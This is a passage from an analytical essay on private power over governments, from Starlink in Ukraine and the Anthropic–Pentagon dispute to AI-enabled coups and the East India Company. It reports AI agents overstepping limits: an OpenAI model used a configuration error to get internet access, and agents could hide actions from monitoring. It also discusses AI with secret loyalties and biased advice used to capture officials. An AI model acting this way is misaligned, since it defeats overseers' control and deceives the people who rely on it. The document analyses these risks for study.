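Musk admitted on 24 October that SpaceX had restricted ordinary Starlink. He said Ukraine's military had broken the terms of service by using it for "offensive drone strikes". WKYU's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026) quotes his posts. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, found the explanation strange, since the speed limit on ordinary terminals already ruled out medium- and long-range strikes. If he is right, Musk's admission doesn't explain why fast drones on Starshield lost their connections.

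Trump later said he had told Musk to "put it back", according to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026). The remark suggests that SpaceX at least operated the controls, since Trump would hardly have needed to ask Musk if the military could lift the limit without the company. It is not evidence of who first ordered the limit.

### The reports about Iran

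The Washington Post reported on 28 November 2026 that Iran had used Starlink against US forces in the first week of March. After American strikes damaged its usual communications, Iran reportedly used the service to direct its units and steer attack drones. Four people told the Post this had happened, and two others described Musk's anger when he found out, according to Paoletto. The Post reported that US Central Command had told the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about Iran's use of the service in a classified update. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, but the Post could not establish whether Starlink played any part.

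SpaceX denied the whole story and demanded a retraction. It said neither the company nor the Pentagon had evidence of Iranian forces using Starlink, "Because it never happened", according to Ya Libnan's *SpaceX denies Iran used Starlink against U.S. forces* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no record of a Central Command report to Hegseth's office on the subject, but did not directly say whether Iran had used the service.

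SpaceX's conduct in March offers some indirect support for the Post. Hours after the Kuwait attack, the company began requiring identity checks for terminals travelling faster than 160 km/h, according to IBTimes Australia's *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink In Attacks On U.S. Forces*. But SpaceX could have done that on suspicion alone. It was also in dispute with the Pentagon, which was flying one-way attack drones on a cheaper plan meant for ground use.

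If the report is true, it shows a limit on the operator's control. SpaceX can block an individual terminal only if it knows who is using it. In Ukraine a friendly government supplied that information, but nobody could supply it in Iran, where people smuggle their terminals in. SpaceX could instead have geofenced the whole country, but that would have cut off dissidents too. The Trump administration had smuggled in about 6,000 terminals after a crackdown on protesters in January.

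Iran's government has had even less control over the service. In June 2025, after the government shut down the internet, Musk announced on X that "the beams are on" (Nesbit, *Elon Musk, Trump’s private citizen war lord?*). Iran then banned Starlink. It also asked a panel of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that coordinates radio frequencies, to make the United States and Norway block the service. It told the panel that it was struggling to find and disable the terminals itself (LexisNexis, 2026).

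### Whose choice prevailed

The Crimea case meets the counterfactual test for decisive influence, at least for one operation. Ukraine's commanders had the authority to decide whether to attack the Russian fleet, and they wanted Starlink coverage for the attack. Musk refused, and his refusal stood. SpaceX was legally free to choose where it offered service, but its choice decided a military question. The Kherson case would also meet the test if Reuters' sources are right, though the effect was smaller because Ukraine retook both Beryslav and Kherson anyway.

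The October 2026 slowdown is harder to classify. If the White House ordered it, Musk was carrying out a customer's policy, and Washington was the one influencing Ukraine. If he acted alone, he overrode Ukraine for ten days and then gave way when the president asked.

Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would "collapse immediately" without Starlink, and added that this was not a threat. Nobody has tested the claim, but fear of a cut-off could shape Ukrainian plans without any open disagreement. But the ability to cause a collapse would not let Musk choose Ukraine's government or its war aims. In October, he agreed with a social media user who wrote that Zelensky had to go, but Zelensky stayed. The Trump administration wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries, but limiting Starlink could not stop the strikes because, according to Cybernews, Ukraine does not use it for those missions.

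### Powers to compel service

American law gives the president some power over a company like SpaceX. The Defense Production Act lets him require it to accept contracts needed for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. The Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign countries. In a war or a proclaimed threat of war, the Communications Act lets him give priority to essential communications and take control of radio stations, with compensation. No one has tested how far either law would let him direct satellite coverage over a foreign battlefield.

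There is no public record of a president using these powers to make SpaceX serve Ukraine. In September 2022 the Pentagon did not yet have its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine. An order to cover Crimea would also have made Washington responsible for helping an attack on the Russian fleet, so officials who feared escalation may have been content with Musk's refusal. In October 2026 the power to compel service belonged to Trump, whose own staff may have ordered the slowdown. Ukraine could not invoke either law itself.

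Presidents can also often get what they want from SpaceX by asking. According to IBTimes Australia, Biden's officials asked the company to disable service for Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon, and Trump's officials asked Musk to get protesters in Iran online. A president therefore has little reason to start a legal fight with a supplier his own forces need.

Republican congressman Brian Fitzpatrick argued that Musk could have broken the law if he had restricted Starshield on his own, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). Nobody has established that he did, and the contract's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

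### Money and substitutes as checks

Congress controls money that SpaceX wants. By 1 October 2026, the company had won at least $6.78 billion in federal work that year, nearly twice its total for all of 2024, and the government provides about 20% of its revenue. Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, told the director of national intelligence that his committee could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control". He could "ring-fence" the money, withholding it until SpaceX meets set conditions. As of 21 November, Congress had imposed no such restriction, and it was unclear whether Himes had the votes, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026).

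The threat is weaker than those sums suggest, because the government also depends on SpaceX. During the Iran war the company raised its monthly charge for using Starshield on one type of attack drone from $5,000 to $25,000. Some military personnel felt "held hostage" in the negotiations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran reportedly used Starlink to attack U.S. forces with drones* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Musk Pocketed More from America's War* reports that Pentagon officials worried about the lack of alternatives on a comparable scale. The Pentagon says it operates within its contracts and is looking for more suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims US Military Used Starlink In Suicide Drones*.

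A second supplier would reduce SpaceX's influence more directly than a threat to its funding, much as the Federal Reserve reduced the need for Morgan. Canada is backing the Telesat Lightspeed network. In Europe, Eutelsat operates the much smaller OneWeb network, and the European Union has commissioned its own secure network, IRIS². *Musk Clarifies Why Starlink Speed Limits Were Throttled In Ukraine* (Durban, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Ukraine has signed a letter of intent with Nokia and the Finnish satellite company ICEYE to build its own satellite communications. Ukraine is also developing "flying modems" to extend the range of its attack drones.

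Ukraine still depends on Starshield. On 12 November, Zelensky said that terminals were once more losing their connections above 161 km/h, which SpaceX denied, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026).

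## AI developers and governments in 2025 and 2026

The US government buys AI models from a few private developers, much as it buys satellite service from SpaceX. In 2026 those developers refused a military demand, helped fund election campaigns, made safety promises to the president and held back models they thought unready. They could decide what to sell, when and to whom, but they could not choose who governed or stop the government from buying elsewhere.

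### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These limits existed only in a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, or alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. SpaceX, by contrast, can cut off a terminal in the middle of a battle.

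In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused despite these threats, which seem hard to justify together because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

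On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

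### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first was illegal. The statute behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She granted a permanent injunction that blocked Hegseth's boycott and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but she left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

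The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation two to one on 25 September. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that defines risk to include sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the law does not require malice, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

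Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Lin had apparently considered the same two incidents and given them little weight. In the first case, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had raised a question about one operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

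The majority also thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company had no access to the model after delivery. Training shapes which requests a model will tend to refuse, so a developer can still influence how the model is used after handing it over.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion remains in force while the request is pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

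| Question | Who has prevailed so far |
|---|---|
| Will Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits? | Anthropic, which refused |
| Will the Pentagon accept the limits in a new contract? | The Pentagon, which refused |
| May the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its supply chain? | The Pentagon, unless a rehearing changes the result |
| Must every agency drop Claude, and every military contractor avoid Anthropic? | Anthropic, under the California injunction |
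| Can the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits? | Nobody, because Hegseth made the threat but the courts have not had to rule on it |

By the counterfactual test, Anthropic had no veto over military operations, although Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power" over them. The Pentagon could look to other developers for AI it could use for any lawful purpose. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore set Claude's terms, but did not determine whether the US military uses AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

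The government's side has a better argument about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they rely on keeps control over lawful uses. This objection would be much stronger if Claude had no substitute, or if every capable developer insisted on the same two limits.

### Rival developers in the 2026 elections

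AI money reached the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The two largest networks were Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, and Public First, which wants stricter rules. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Amodei helped to fund Public First. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a main point of dispute was whether Congress should override state AI laws with a single national system.

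NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

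Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and the architect of its AI law, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Public First, which supported him, spent $15 million on the race, and Leading the Future, which opposed him, spent $8 million. He lost, but the result alone doesn't show whether Leading the Future's spending caused his defeat.

Leading the Future's tally of winners is also misleading, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If, for example, 38 of the 48 would have won without its help, its money could have mattered in only ten races, of which it won three. The actual number of safe seats isn't known, but the network did badly in several races that were in doubt. Republicans it supported in Montana and North Carolina lost, as did Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won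 by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of what the network and a linked committee spent on her range from about $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because they count different committees.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that put their primary spending at $50.7 million. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By then AI had become a liability for candidates. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

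Individual donors spent far more. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, put more than $445 million into the elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats nevertheless won control of Congress.

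These donors did not have decisive influence over who would govern, because voters chose otherwise. Election results are a poorer guide to the donors' influence in legislatures. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores may quietly drop an AI bill, and nobody would record that as a victory for the donors. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told Wired that Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

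The rivalry between developers offers some protection, because if one network attacks a legislator, the legislator can turn to the other for help. But this protection applies only to questions on which the networks disagree. Both promote AI, so a politician who wanted to stop its development altogether could not expect money from either.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

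The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board reviews both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

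The accord has no enforcement mechanism, so a signatory that skips a promised audit faces no penalty under it. Developers that did not sign have made no commitment. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories also hire their own auditors. Some statutes, however, place duties on AI developers. A later section covers those statutes and who controls the companies' boards.

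On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies and is likely to demand documents and executives' testimony. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

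Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they would introduce controls. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. It is too early to know whether they will keep their promises.

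The counterfactual test is hard to apply here because the White House and the companies have not publicly disagreed about the accord. Trump had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, so he may have wanted a voluntary pledge, as the companies did. His administration has put its authority behind a private arrangement and left most of the details to the firms, as the Treasury did with its deposits in 1907. A real test would come if an auditor judged a model dangerous and the company wanted to release it anyway. Under the accord, the board would decide, and an official who wanted to stop the release would need some other legal power.

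### Pausing, restricting and withholding

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, to find and fix weak points. It restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

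OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

Anthropic had made a different choice in April with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, then introduced it through a defensive cybersecurity programme and later gave government partners access.

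Such choices affect people who have no part in them. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. Giving it only to selected defenders keeps it from criminals, but every hospital or small country outside the programme has to wait for it. Withholding a model from everyone avoids the harm it might do but also delays any benefits. A minister making these decisions would normally need a legal basis, courts could review her actions, and voters could eventually remove her government. The executives who made them had no such duties to the people affected.

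Withholding a model, like releasing it, is therefore a use of power. OpenAI decided to pause, and it also decided when the danger had passed. The pause may well have been the right decision, and many people would have wanted it to last longer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

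The pauses do not fit the definition of decisive influence very well, because the companies were formally entitled to decide. In June, Trump ordered a system for examining the most advanced models before release, but it was voluntary. Like Morgan, the developers made decisions of public importance that the law had not given to any official.

Competition limits what one company can achieve by withholding a model. If a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival withholds a model for six months, the rival can sell customers an equivalent after three. For the remaining three months, the developer loses business without delaying the technology. A pause agreed on by all the leading developers would have a much larger effect, and would give a handful of executives far more power.

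### Does the state still dominate?

The answer depends largely on whether one considers a single developer or all of them together.

The government can act against a single company within hours. Agencies began cutting off Claude the day Trump posted his order. Anthropic told the California court that, without an injunction, it stood to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. Trump also threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, so other developers know that setting limits could lose them government business. The new Congress can also investigate,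 and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. Developers have no comparable power over the government. Anthropic had to ask federal judges for protection, and it won in only one of two courts. On this view, developers make large decisions only because the government has so far let them.

Anthropic, however, kept its two limits and survived. It listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, although Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". In April, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat, the White House was discussing how to work with it on Mythos,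 and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Officials also depend on developers for information. OpenAI itself has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and under the accord the companies choose who audits them. The government could exclude Anthropic because other developers would sell to it on the government's terms. Nobody knows what it would do if all the developers refused the same demand, or if one of them had a model that no rival could match.

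## How AI could give its controllers decisive influence, compared with the historical cases

In 2026 no AI developer could overrule the US government, largely because officials who disliked one company's terms could buy from another. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how that could change. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can use robots to do physical work. In 2025 many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years, but opinions varied widely.

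### Doing without other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist. Forethought argues that AI could take over their jobs and obey one person. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. If AI had been able to run the government offices and the economy, the officers might not have had to give up power.

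A plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh explains military coups by what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most go along with whoever seems to be winning. A tenth of the forces can prevail if the other nine-tenths believe everyone else has accepted the new leader. Claus explains shadow systems in much the same way, with officials in place of soldiers. If most officers consulted the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could make them believe the coup had broad support by telling them all so at once.

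AI systems could also have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group while appearing to serve their users. Forethought compares such a system to a spy. Unlike a human spy, a compromised system can be copied by its developer into a whole workforce, which might then help build its successors. Researchers had already trained models that hid a goal until they could act on it, but Forethought judged that secretly compromising a prominent system would be very difficult in 2025.

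Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs may leave fewer companies developing them, and fewer employees at each company will need the best model once AI does the research. Exclusive access would make secret loyalties harder to find, because auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

Davidson thinks a president and a company would face different obstacles. A president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and claim that the law supports this. A developer already has the strongest systems, but it has no right to the army's obedience, so it would have to hide what it was doing. Someone testing an old model years later might still discover it. Another obstacle is that armed forces use many kinds of equipment from many contractors and look for foreign infiltration. Davidson calls the company route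 more speculative, partly because it has so few precedents.

### When nobody seizes power

A coup, even a gradual one, ends with someone holding power that the constitution gave to others, so opponents can at least see whom to resist. In a quieter version, the president, legislature and courts remain in place, but their decisions come to follow the wishes of whoever controls the AI they use. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a story about a fictional developer called Apex AI.

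The quiet version is hard to fit under the definition of decisive influence, because persuading a minister does not normally count as overruling her. But Apex's executives control the facts and forecasts she relies on, so the right test is whether she would have decided differently given an honest analysis. If she would have, the executives made the decision, even though she sincerely believes that she did.

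An official who relies on an AI's analysis would be in a similar position to Theodore Roosevelt in 1907, when he let US Steel buy a competitor based on facts US Steel supplied. This kind of influence leaves no disagreement to examine, so someone has to produce an independent analysis and see whether it would have changed the official's mind.

### The Apex story

#### A lead and three seats

In 2029 Apex's AI becomes as good as human scientists at AI research, and each generation of AI begins to improve the next. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into a classified project under an Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

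The story assumes that automated research produces a lead large enough to matter and that the government reacts by centralising. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that AI companies are racing to automate research. No one knows how much that would accelerate progress, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the acceleration might soon fizzle out. The government has not merged the developers. In 2026 it bought from several of them and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

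With three of the nine seats, Apex needs only two more votes for a majority, so a small shift in the other members' opinions can greatly improve its chances. Suppose each of the other six members independently has a 30% chance of siding with Apex. Apex then gets at least two of their votes 58% of the time. If slanted advice raises each member's chance to 40%, Apex wins 77% of the time, even though no member has taken an order and each still votes against Apex more often than not. The example leaves out the possibility that one misleading analysis could move several members together, since all six consult the same adviser.

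#### Analysis and advice

By 2032 Apex wants to merge with another developer, Paradox AI. Together they would control 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually older Apex or Paradox models, about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it.

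A supplier can gain influence this way only if its model's advice favours it, officials fail to notice the bias, and they act on the advice. Executives could train the bias in deliberately. It could also arise because nobody considered how training might skew a model's advice about its maker. In the story, less advanced models cannot detect the bias, so an official who asks one of them for a second opinion gets no help.

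Training can continue to shape a model's behaviour after the developer has handed it over, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrated. But Claude's refusals were obvious to the people who encountered them. A hidden bias in economic forecasts would be much harder to produce, and nobody has shown that a developer has done this to a government.

#### How persuasive is AI?

The evidence is better on whether AI changes people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

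| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Many of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Even after this coaching they were 4.1 points behind the AI.

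The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, that number correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

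The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

The most worrying finding for the Apex story is that participants were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims was false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. If officials are no better at spotting false claims, the quality of the advice they get will depend on whoever trains the adviser.

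But the effects faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Council members would consult their adviser every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make people more sceptical.

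Officials also differ from the participants in these experiments, who were paid volunteers talking to a stranger for 15 minutes. An official has staff, colleagues and lobbyists who will attack a bad argument. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). The experiments make it plausible that an AI adviser could sway a council on a close question, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so for years without anyone noticing.

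#### Drafting

By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, compare the options and determine what information reaches the other members. This gives the executives so much influence over the council that they no longer need to take over openly, though they could.

Whoever writes the first draft sets the terms of the discussion, and an option that nobody writes down is seldom chosen. Choi Soon-sil had some of this power when she edited Park Geun-hye's speeches. Governments usually limit this power by having one body criticise another's work, for example when a finance ministry examines a spending proposal. The story assumes that the council lets the same suppliers write the proposals, evaluate them and filter the news about their results. A council that used AI for all three tasks but bought it from rival developers would be much harder to mislead. The Pentagon's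 ability to replace Claude suggests that such separation was still possible in 2026.

#### Revenue

In the story, AI companies also generate most federal tax revenue by 2032, while unemployment rises. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals depend less on taxpayers and become less accountable to them. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work would have less reason to keep them prosperous, and strikes would no longer put pressure on it.

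Citizens would become weaker for that reason, but the companies would not necessarily become stronger. Many oil states dominate the firms that pump their oil, because the firms cannot move the oil fields. An AI company gains power over a government that taxes it only if it can credibly threaten to move, slow down or stop, and no other company would take its place. The revenue it provides therefore adds to its influence mainly when the government already lacks an alternative.

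The assumption is also far from present conditions. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output. The automation forecasts it cites vary widely. In one survey, AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but did not reach even odds for the automation of all occupations until 2116.

### A company with an army: Bengal, 1757–1784

Most private people and firms that have influenced governments commanded no troops, though the East India Company, a London trading business with a royal charter from 1600, had its own soldiers. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power, and suggests two reasons: the soldiers who operate the weapons are loyal to the state, and several suppliers would have to conspire.

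In June 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 Company troops under Robert Clive defeated the far larger army of Siraj-ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Clive had already made a deal with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his men out of the fighting. The Company then made Mir Jafar nawab. In 1760 it replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

Mir Qasim's reign shows that the Company had more power than the nawab. The Company's men traded privately without paying customs duties, which ruined local merchants who had to pay them. In 1763 Mir Qasim used his authority as nawab to abolish the duties for everyone. The Company went to war with him and put Mir Jafar back on the throne. It defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar in October 1764. When Mir Jafar died the following year, the Company decided who would succeed him.

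The Company obtained formal power over the province's finances only in August 1765, when the emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The nawab remained responsible for order and criminal justice, but the Company controlled the money and the army he would have needed to provide them. A terrible famine struck in 1769–70, while authority was divided this way.

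Parliament acted when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a Supreme Court in Calcutta. It banned officials from taking presents and required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence on revenue and civil and military affairs. The India Act of 1784 put a government Board of Control in charge of the Company's political decisions but left trade and most appointments to the directors.

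These laws came 16 and 27 years after Plassey. Parliament could impose them because the Company depended on a British charter and British money. Neither the nawab nor the people of Bengal had any such power over it. A country that uses foreign AI today could be in a similar position. The supplier's home government might eventually control the supplier, but for its own purposes. Ukraine experienced something like this in October 2026, when it could not find out whether Washington or SpaceX had slowed its satellite service.

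In 2026, AI developers supplied armed forces, but officers still commanded the troops. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for those officers, who can bargain over pay or resign together. This constrained even the East India Company. In 1766 many of its European officers resigned together over a cut in their allowances, and Clive had to break the protest to keep his army.

### Other differences from earlier cases

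#### Cooperation

Cosimo de' Medici needed dozens of allied families, and the Guptas allegedly needed ministers, directors and managers. The quiet Apex takeover needs only a few executives and a council that doesn't notice. If AI could replace large workforces, many other undertakings would also need fewer people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Today's AI developers still depend on engineers, chip factories, power companies and outside investors, any of whom could object or alert others.

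#### Speed

Morgan arranged rescues within hours, and DOGE's actions at USAID were weeks ahead of the courts. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, which would put those who act even further ahead of those who review their actions. The Apex story, however, unfolds slowly, from 2029 to 2035, which is long enough for three congressional elections and a presidential one. Voters could intervene several times but don't because they have been misinformed, so the outcome depends more on secrecy than on speed.

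#### Visibility

Informal influence usually comes to light through a witness or a document. Zhao Ziyang told Gorbachev about the secret decision on Deng, and journalists found a tablet computer with drafts of Park's speeches. A biased AI adviser could operate without human witnesses, but it might leave better records than the oral orders that a judge inferred in the USAID case. Investigators could ask a stored copy of the model the same question thousands of times, changing only which company benefits from the answer. They can do this only if the developer has kept the model and has to hand it over.

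#### Dependence

The United States took six years to build a public replacement for Morgan. A government notices at once when credit or a satellite connection stops, and then has a strong reason to look for another supplier. Slanted advice still arrives on time and may look excellent, so a government can grow dependent on it without a crisis that exposes the problem. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but AI companies' political influence as reversible. If he is right about both, a government could reduce a company's lobbying power and still be unable to do without its product.

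#### Death

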